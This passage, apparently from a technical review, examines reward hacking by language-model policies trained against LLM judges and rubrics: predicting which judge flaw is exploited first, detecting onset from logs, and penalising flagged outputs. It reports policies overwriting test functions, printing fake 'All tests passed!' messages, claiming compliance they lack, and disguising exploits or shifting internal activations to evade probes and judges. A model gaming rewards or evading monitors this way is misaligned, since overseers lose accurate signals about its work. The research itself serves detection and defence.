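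In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy writes the pattern. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in six runs and was the one the policy wrote most often in two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

Those 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. The researchers also planted exploits in about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than real training data would contain. To address both problems, they did six more runs, each from its own starting policy, in which two patterns together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. One pattern was more common and the other was more acceptable to the judge. Exposure correctly predicted which exploit came first in all six runs. The table shows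 one of the two runs for each pair of patterns.

| Judge | Pattern | Share of responses | False-positive rate | Exposure | First exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | Yes |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | No |
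| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

Fixing only the most exposed flaw does little to delay exploitation. When Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern exploited first, the policy exploited another one instead, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original runs. In six runs, a second pattern spread after the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. A flaw with a high false-positive rate is therefore worth fixing even if the policy rarely triggers it at the start.

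### Why hard prompts carry the risk

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It appeared in 12 of the 21 hard runs with planted patterns and in none of the 12 easy runs, where the policy had solved each problem five to seven times in eight. Some patterns in the easy runs went unexploited at exposures as high as 9.4, while an exposure of 1.92 was enough for exploitation on hard problems.

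The GRPO advantage formula explains most of this. Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 to a share q of the G outputs in a group and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is q. The standard deviation, calculated with G − 1 in the denominator, is √(Gq(1 − q)/(G − 1)). Each accepted output then has an advantage of

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{(G-1)(1-q)}{G\,q}}$$

In a group of eight, an exploit that is the only accepted output has an advantage of 2.47. If the judge accepts five other outputs, the advantage falls to 0.54. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* and also concluded that training reinforces an exploit most when few other outputs in its group pass. Early in training, the vulnerable judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiment accepted about a fifth of responses to hard problems and almost two thirds of responses to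 easy ones. An accepted exploit's advantage was therefore about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

Rejected exploits also affect training, because they have negative advantages. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability f, the average advantage of a response that uses it is proportional to

$$\frac{f(1-q) - (1-f)\,q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts responses containing it more often than the average response. The examples of padding and claims of compliance show how much this can matter. The last two columns show the average advantage multiplied by the number of responses with the pattern per step.

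| Share of all responses accepted | Padding (accepted 40% of the time) | Claims of compliance (accepted 90% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (hard prompts) | +6.4 | +2.2 |
| 60% (easy prompts) | −5.2 | +0.8 |

Padding is the bigger threat on hard prompts, but training would suppress it on easy ones, where claims of compliance would still spread, though slowly. This correction also explains a failed prediction. In one run with a pattern blocked, exposure predicted that the policy would exploit the fake system message, but the judge accepted that message 30% of the time and the average response 26% of the time. The message had almost no advantage, and the policy didn't exploit it.

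The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. The judges accepted the planted patterns 14.7% of the time on both sets, so they were no easier to fool on the hard problems.

For a written principle, the hard prompts are those on which the policy rarely complies. The developer can't just remove them, because they are where the policy has the most room to improve. Showing the policy some complying replies before reinforcement learning might help, because honest replies would then compete with the exploits for reward. The order of prompts may matter too. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that training on easy programming problems first led to reward hacking earlier than many other orders did, possibly because it left the hard problems concentrated at the end.

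### What exposure doesn't predict

Exposure predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first better than it predicts when the policy will exploit it. Deng and colleagues ran 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded when hacks made up at least half the outputs. Policies that hacked more at the start didn't always reach that point sooner. The timing also depended on the order of prompts, the learning rate and the number of outputs per prompt, and policies reached that point earlier with more outputs per prompt. Lyu and colleagues kept these settings fixed, which probably helps explain why exposure tracked timing well in their runs.

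Nor does exposure measure how much damage an exploit will do. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded any answer containing "python", accuracy collapsed because the policy wrote imitation code with invented results. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of mostly correct working, and accuracy only levelled off below that of normal training. To capture the difference, they averaged the true advantage A* over the set S of outputs that contain the pattern:

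$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} A^*(y)$$

Common patterns tended to cause collapse when C was negative and to stall progress when C was positive. A developer can estimate C from the same samples as exposure if people or a trusted judge grade them. A sentence claiming compliance does less harm if the policy adds it to candid replies than if the policy substitutes it for candour.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies reward flaws that nobody planted. The reward came from the few tests supplied with each of 250 short programming tasks, and some of those tests accepted wrong programs. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the policy before training and checked them with a much larger set of tests. This audit predicted which tasks would give false rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. But after 400 steps, a policy trained on the flawed tests scored only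 0.20 points lower on new tasks than one trained on the larger set. The false rewards inflated the training score but did not spread, apparently because they went to ordinary mistakes that the policy was already making.

The prediction experiment used only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with reference answers. Before planting, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses showed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03. The three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

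Reward flaws that nobody planted can still be harmful. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues and in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, policies discovered on their own that nearly empty outputs could exploit the reward. The policy in the latter had 7 billion parameters and trained for about 450 steps. A larger policy or a longer run can reach exploits that seem too rare to matter in a short audit. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, describes searching for exploits before training and continuing to audit throughout, because the policy may find shortcuts that the initial search missed.

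### Embedding and entailment scorers

None of these experiments used an embedding or entailment score as the reward, so applying the audit to them is an inference. Their scores are graded, which means that a false-positive rate exists only if the developer sets a passing threshold. Without one, the natural replacement for exposure is

$$N \times p \times \frac{\bar s_{\text{pattern}} - \bar s}{\sigma}$$

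where s̄ with the subscript is the pattern's average score, and s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's scores on the same prompt. For scores of 0 and 1, this reduces to the average advantage multiplied by the number of responses that show the pattern.

Easy prompts would protect less against exploits with an embedding reward. Under a pass-or-fail judge, an output that exploits the judge gains no advantage when every other output in its group also passes. But with the illustrative cosines from the vitamin D example, one announcing reply (0.69) among seven complying ones (0.29) has an advantage of 2.47, the same as it would have if it were the only reply to pass a judge.

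When the target is a reference answer, the test set should include answers that reverse the reference's meaning by changing one word, vague answers that would fit almost any question, and answers that repeat "sticky" tokens. The developer should compare each with a faithful paraphrase of the same reference.

For an entailment scorer, the developer has to label the test outputs by the quality they want, not by whether the entailment holds. Otherwise the audit would pass summaries that are uselessly vague, because the source entails them. When the reply is the premise, the most informative test is to score a bad reply, add a sentence that states the hypothesis, and score it again. The rise in score is the reward the policy would earn for adding that sentence.

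## Detecting and limiting exploitation during training

An audit before training can miss exploits, and a rising proxy reward can't reveal them, so the developer needs other ways to catch them during the run.

### Dating the start of hacking

In an ordinary run nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so nobody can say how quickly a warning sign picked it up. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL to supply that date. They added a known bias to a judge:

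$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha\, b$$

Here J_unbiased is an ordinary judge's score against a rubric. A second judge sets b to 1 if the reply contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. The policy trains on the sum, but the researchers can see both parts. ("Unbiased" means only that this score lacks the added bias. The ordinary judge still has its own.)

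The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, rewarding one of four features in each run: particular words, a polite or reassuring closing, praise of the reply itself, or a fixed layout. They tested each feature on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct, for a total of eight settings.

Their definition of onset uses two measures. The first is the average difference between the biased and ordinary scores. The bonus is 0.5, so a difference of 0.10 means a fifth of all replies earned it. The second is the share of top-scoring replies that contain the feature. Onset is the first step at which both the smoothed difference and the share reach their thresholds. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 for the difference and from 15% to 30% for the share, and used the onset step that came up most often. Deng and colleagues defined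 onset as the point when half of all outputs were hacks, so onset times from different papers aren't comparable.

Six of the eight settings produced hacking. The benchmark in the last column is HealthBench or, for VerInstruct, the instruction-following test IFBench.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
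| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The policy never exploited the polite closing on VerInstruct or the fixed layout on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely wrote them there.

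Training without the added bias gave 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench, and every hacked policy scored lower. But two of the hacked policies still beat the untrained model's 42.8 on HealthBench, so a developer who only compared scores before and after training would have passed them both. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares replies, was even less help because the VerInstruct policy that praised itself scored 10.5, while the one trained without the bias scored 8.5.

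Of these features, self-praise is the most similar to the announcing reply about vitamin D. It appeared last, did the most damage, and would have gone undetected in a 300-step trial run on either set of prompts.

### Why the policy finds some biases sooner

The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly a feature was associated with good replies, meaning those the ordinary judge scored above 0.5, during the first 60 steps. It is the odds of the feature among good replies divided by the odds among the other replies. If one in ten of the other replies contained self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 would mean that about one in 18 good replies did.

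GRPO rewards whole replies, so a feature that often appears in good replies gets some reinforcement from the task itself. Self-praise appeared mostly in weaker replies, so its bonus had to offset their lower scores before training could reinforce it.

Within each set of prompts, the order of the onsets matches the order of the odds ratios. With three runs in each set, chance alone would produce this one time in 36. The order also held with α set to 0.3 or 1.0, but the evidence is thin. Lyu and colleagues calculate exposure, the number of rewarded bad outputs per step. Exposure accounts for how common a feature is but not for what it tends to accompany, so it and the odds ratio could complement each other.

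Once hacking began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs, so evaluating a policy only every 100 steps could miss most of the transition. The fixed layout spread more slowly, probably because it is harder to write. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

### Finding the onset from the log

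Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs. It is given the prompts, rubrics, replies and total scores, but not how much of each score comes from quality and how much from the bonus. It compares early replies with late ones to look for a possible shortcut, then measures how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it starts to spread.

The best version found all six onsets with an average error of 20 steps, for about five cents per run. Most of the error came from the fixed layout, where the agent chose step 383, which is 82 steps from the official onset but within the range the thresholds allow. A simpler monitor, which used the same language model to read three replies at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, missed three of the six onsets. A reply that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal by itself and becomes suspicious only when nearly every reply ends that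 way.

All six runs contained hacking, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also read completed logs, in which the shortcut had already become obvious, and an agent monitoring a live run would have less to compare. The shortcuts all left recognisable traces in the text, but *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports policies that exploited mathematics judges with ordinary wrong solutions, which a search for odd phrases wouldn't catch.

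### What to log

The most useful record is a pair of curves showing the proxy reward and the reference evaluation. Yang and colleagues graded replies to separate test prompts every 20 steps, using both the training judge and a stronger one. In their largest medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. The gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points.

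A large difference between the two judges' scores isn't a warning in itself, since one judge may be stricter. But a constant difference in strictness can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The difference may not stay constant, however. A reference judge that penalizes long replies would give a policy lower scores as its replies grew, even if nothing else got worse, so the developer should also read replies from before and after the peak.

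The reference evaluation needs different criteria from the reward, as well as a different judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical rubrics raised a policy's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training hadn't used. The same judge graded both sets of criteria. A judge from the same model family as the training judge also found a loss, but a smaller one.

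Several cheaper signals can show where to look:

- **Claims of compliance.** *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when it had left out the required derivation. Its researchers used phrase matching to flag such replies, then had a judge regrade them with instructions not to reward the claims alone.
- **Identical rewards.** *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures the share of reply pairs in a group with the same reward, and the share of groups in which every reply has the same reward. In one *OPD Before RL* run, all eight replies had full marks in 41.2% of groups by step 600. Only a length penalty or another reward could still affect the update for those groups.
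- **Length and variety.** Late in Yang and colleagues' largest science run without dropout, every reply reached the length limit. The policy's entropy averaged 0.295, compared with 0.347 when the researchers dropped half the criteria.

None of these proves that hacking is under way. A policy that has mastered easy prompts also produces identical rewards.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

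Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no judge at all, called the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's own prompt and sampled ten replies to each of 300 questions. They then compared how probable those replies were under the same policy with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ell_{\text{question}}(o_i) - \ell_{\text{question + rubric}}(o_i)\right]$$

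Each o is one of the n replies, and ℓ is its average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because replies written with the rubric in the prompt are more probable when the prompt includes it. If the averages are −0.80 without the rubric and −0.50 with it, the gap is −0.30. A gap closer to zero means the policy's ordinary replies have become more like the ones it writes with the rubric in the prompt.

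This might work because even the untrained policy followed a visible rubric well. With the rubric in the prompt, its medical replies scored 0.75 with the reference panel, about twice the best score that the policy trained against the weak judge reached without the rubric. Replies written with the rubric scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout that training run, so they gave a steady standard. As the policy learns to include what the rubric asks for, such replies become more probable without the rubric. Their probability stops rising when the policy starts to learn text that merely fools the judge.

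Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's reward in every run. In the medical runs with the weak judge, both peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter one. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the reward at step 400. Reply length doesn't explain the pattern, because replies grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

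Stopping at the right time made little difference in those three medical runs. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward would have lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of panel reward on a 100-point scale, while using the gap lost at most 0.13. Nobody has shown that the gap works as a stopping signal in a run where quality collapses.

The gap also can't detect faults that the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, it kept moving toward zero until the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model. The gap can partly replace a panel that checks the judge's marks, but the developer still needs an evaluation that doesn't use the rubric.

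### What each control costs

| Control | Extra cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | A higher price for every reply scored | Faults that the criteria omit |
| Several judges | Another set of calls for each judge | Errors that the judges share |
| KL penalty | Little compute, but less learning | Which replies the scorer favours |
| Early stopping | Regular reference evaluations | Quality that falls from the start |
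| Penalising flagged outputs | A detector, plus penalties on some good outputs | Exploits disguised from the detector |
| Discarding flagged outputs | A detector and a smaller batch | Exploits that the detector misses |

A stronger judge greatly reduced exploitation in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, but stronger judges can be expensive. Yang and colleagues' reference judge cost about 20 times as much as their training judge. Using the expensive judge only for periodic checks is much cheaper than using it to grade every training output. With 256 outputs per step, the training judge grades 5,120 outputs in 20 steps. If the expensive judge graded 300 test replies every 20 steps, that would cost as much as having the training judge grade another 6,000 outputs, roughly doubling the grading bill.

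Cheaper options exist between the two extremes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B agreed with their panel on 90.4% of medical criteria, compared with 92.1% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, their strong judge. The smaller model would still need testing on outputs that ought to fail.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If two judges each accept 30% of a certain kind of bad output, requiring both to accept it lowers the rate to 9% if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 30% if they make the same ones. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), policies learned to disguise exploits from one judge, whose accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges from other companies, not used in training,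 fell by 30% to 34%.

The KL penalty is easy to add, but the new evidence that it limits exploitation is weak. The policy exploited the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, all of which used a coefficient of 0.01. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested coefficients up to 0.04. At 0.04 the score on the physicians' criteria recovered, but only because the policy had hardly moved from the untrained model. Changing the reward worked better. When a reply earned credit only by meeting a whole group of related criteria, the score rose from 26.0 to 34.9 with no loss on the prompt-specific criteria.

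Early stopping can save a great deal when quality rises before it falls. Yang and colleagues' largest science policy reached 67.5 near step 200 but averaged 50.4 over steps 400 to 600. Keeping the best checkpoint would have been worth about 17 points, compared with 7 from dropping half the criteria at random. (The 17 is slightly generous, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.)

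In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping training after a set number of consecutive falls in the evaluation score and keeping the best checkpoint. They tested the rule only in a simulator, so the number of falls to wait for is still a matter of judgement. If quality is flat and only noise moves the score, two falls in a row happen one time in six, and three one time in 24. Waiting for a third fall wastes only some compute, because the best checkpoint is kept, whereas stopping too soon gives up any later improvement.

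Early stopping fails when quality falls from the start. In a repeat of the medical training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, so the untrained model was the best checkpoint by that measure.

### Penalising or discarding flagged outputs

A developer who knows roughly what an exploit looks like can add a detector and penalise what it flags. Wong and colleagues tested this on programming problems where Qwen3-4B could pass by overwriting the function that tested its code. The detector was either a language-model judge or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activations. They ran each setting ten times, and with a simple penalty from either detector, most runs still ended in hacking.

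A detector that looks accurate can still fail to deter exploits. Code earned 0.5 for compiling and 3.0 for passing the tests, and a detected exploit lost 3.0. If the detector catches 90% of exploits, an exploit earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. This is less than the roughly 1.25 that an honest attempt earned after allowing for failures and false alarms. But if the policy finds a disguise that lowers the detection rate to 70%, an exploit earns 1.4 on average, which is more than an honest attempt.

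Even at 70% accuracy, simulated detectors that made random mistakes worked as well as or better than real detectors that were at least as accurate before training. The real detectors made mistakes that the policy could learn to trigger. When trained against the judge, the policy began to justify its exploits. The share of exploits with an explanation after the code rose from 5% without the judge to 29% with it, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. A few printed "All tests passed!", a code version of the announcing reply. These features were only weakly correlated with the judge's errors, so they probably explain only part of the evasion.

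The policy first got past the probe by writing exploits that the probe already misclassified. Later the policy's internal activations changed, so the probe gave lower scores to text it would have flagged in the original model. A probe trained on exploits from three earlier runs prevented most hacking, but the activations still shifted when the researchers changed the random seed. A detector can therefore be getting weaker even when the hacking rate is low.

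*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Using detectors to shape the reward kept hacking low in all three runs, though direct penalties were less reliable. After training, the detectors still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of hacking responses. This suggests that detectors can remain effective after training, but a fixed set can't include ways of hiding hacks that the policy learned later.

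In Wong and colleagues' experiments, stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also rewarded evasion more. With the heaviest penalty, which grew with the detector's score, 40% of runs ended with the policy writing only wrong answers that evaded the probe. Discarding flagged outputs prevented the shift in activations, presumably because it gives the policy no direct reward for lowering the probe's score. It didn't stop exploits that the probe already missed, and it didn't help when the detector was a judge. Discarding also shrinks the batch, so each missed exploit has more influence on the update.

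More capable judges were harder to fool. Four judges had similar accuracy before training, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. Policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the detector solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3-235B. Asking the judge to reason first helped Qwen but hurt GLM.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. Every unmonitored run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% of those on the easiest set, and doubling the length of the runs on the easiest set made little difference.

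Wong and colleagues then combined easier prompts, a more sensitive detector and a stronger judge in two other tasks. In medical conversations, where the exploit was agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the hacking rate was 23 percentage points lower than with unmonitored training. In biographies, where the exploit was inventing facts, the rate was 86 points lower. The best version with a probe lowered the biography rate by only 9 points, because the probe detected only about 30% of the exploits that emerged.

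A detector that affects the reward shouldn't also serve as the reference evaluation. Once the policy has trained against it, a fall in flagged outputs could mean either that the policy is hacking less or that its hacking has become harder to detect.

### Where to stop: a worked log

In the illustrative log below, a policy trains on the principle "The reply should say when the evidence is uncertain", and a judge that uses little compute scores its replies. Every 50 steps, a stronger judge that isn't given the training prompt's criteria grades the policy's replies to 300 separate questions. The fourth column gives the share of top-scoring replies that include a claim to be candid about the evidence.

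| Step | Proxy reward | Reference score | Claims of candour | Groups with identical rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 2% | 10% |
| 150 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 6% | 14% |
| 200 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 24% | 27% |
| 250 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 61% | 46% |

By step 150, the difference between the two scores has grown from 0.04 to 0.10, but the reference score is still rising, so training should continue. At step 200, the reference score has fallen by 0.05. If the standard error of a change between checkpoints is about 0.02, noise is unlikely to explain the fall. Claims of candour have also quadrupled, which suggests that the policy is exploiting a tendency to reward them.

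The developer should stop at step 200 and keep the checkpoint from step 150. A developer who waits for two falls would stop at step 250, 50 steps later, and keep the same checkpoint. A developer who chooses by proxy reward would keep the checkpoint from step 250, which is worse than the one from step 50.

Resuming from step 150 with the same judge would probably repeat the failure sooner, because that checkpoint already writes the claim more often than the original policy did. The developer should first correct the judge so that it gives no credit for the claim alone, then test the corrected judge on replies from steps 200 and 250. Restarting from step 100 instead would lose 50 more steps of progress, but the policy would start out making the claim only rarely.
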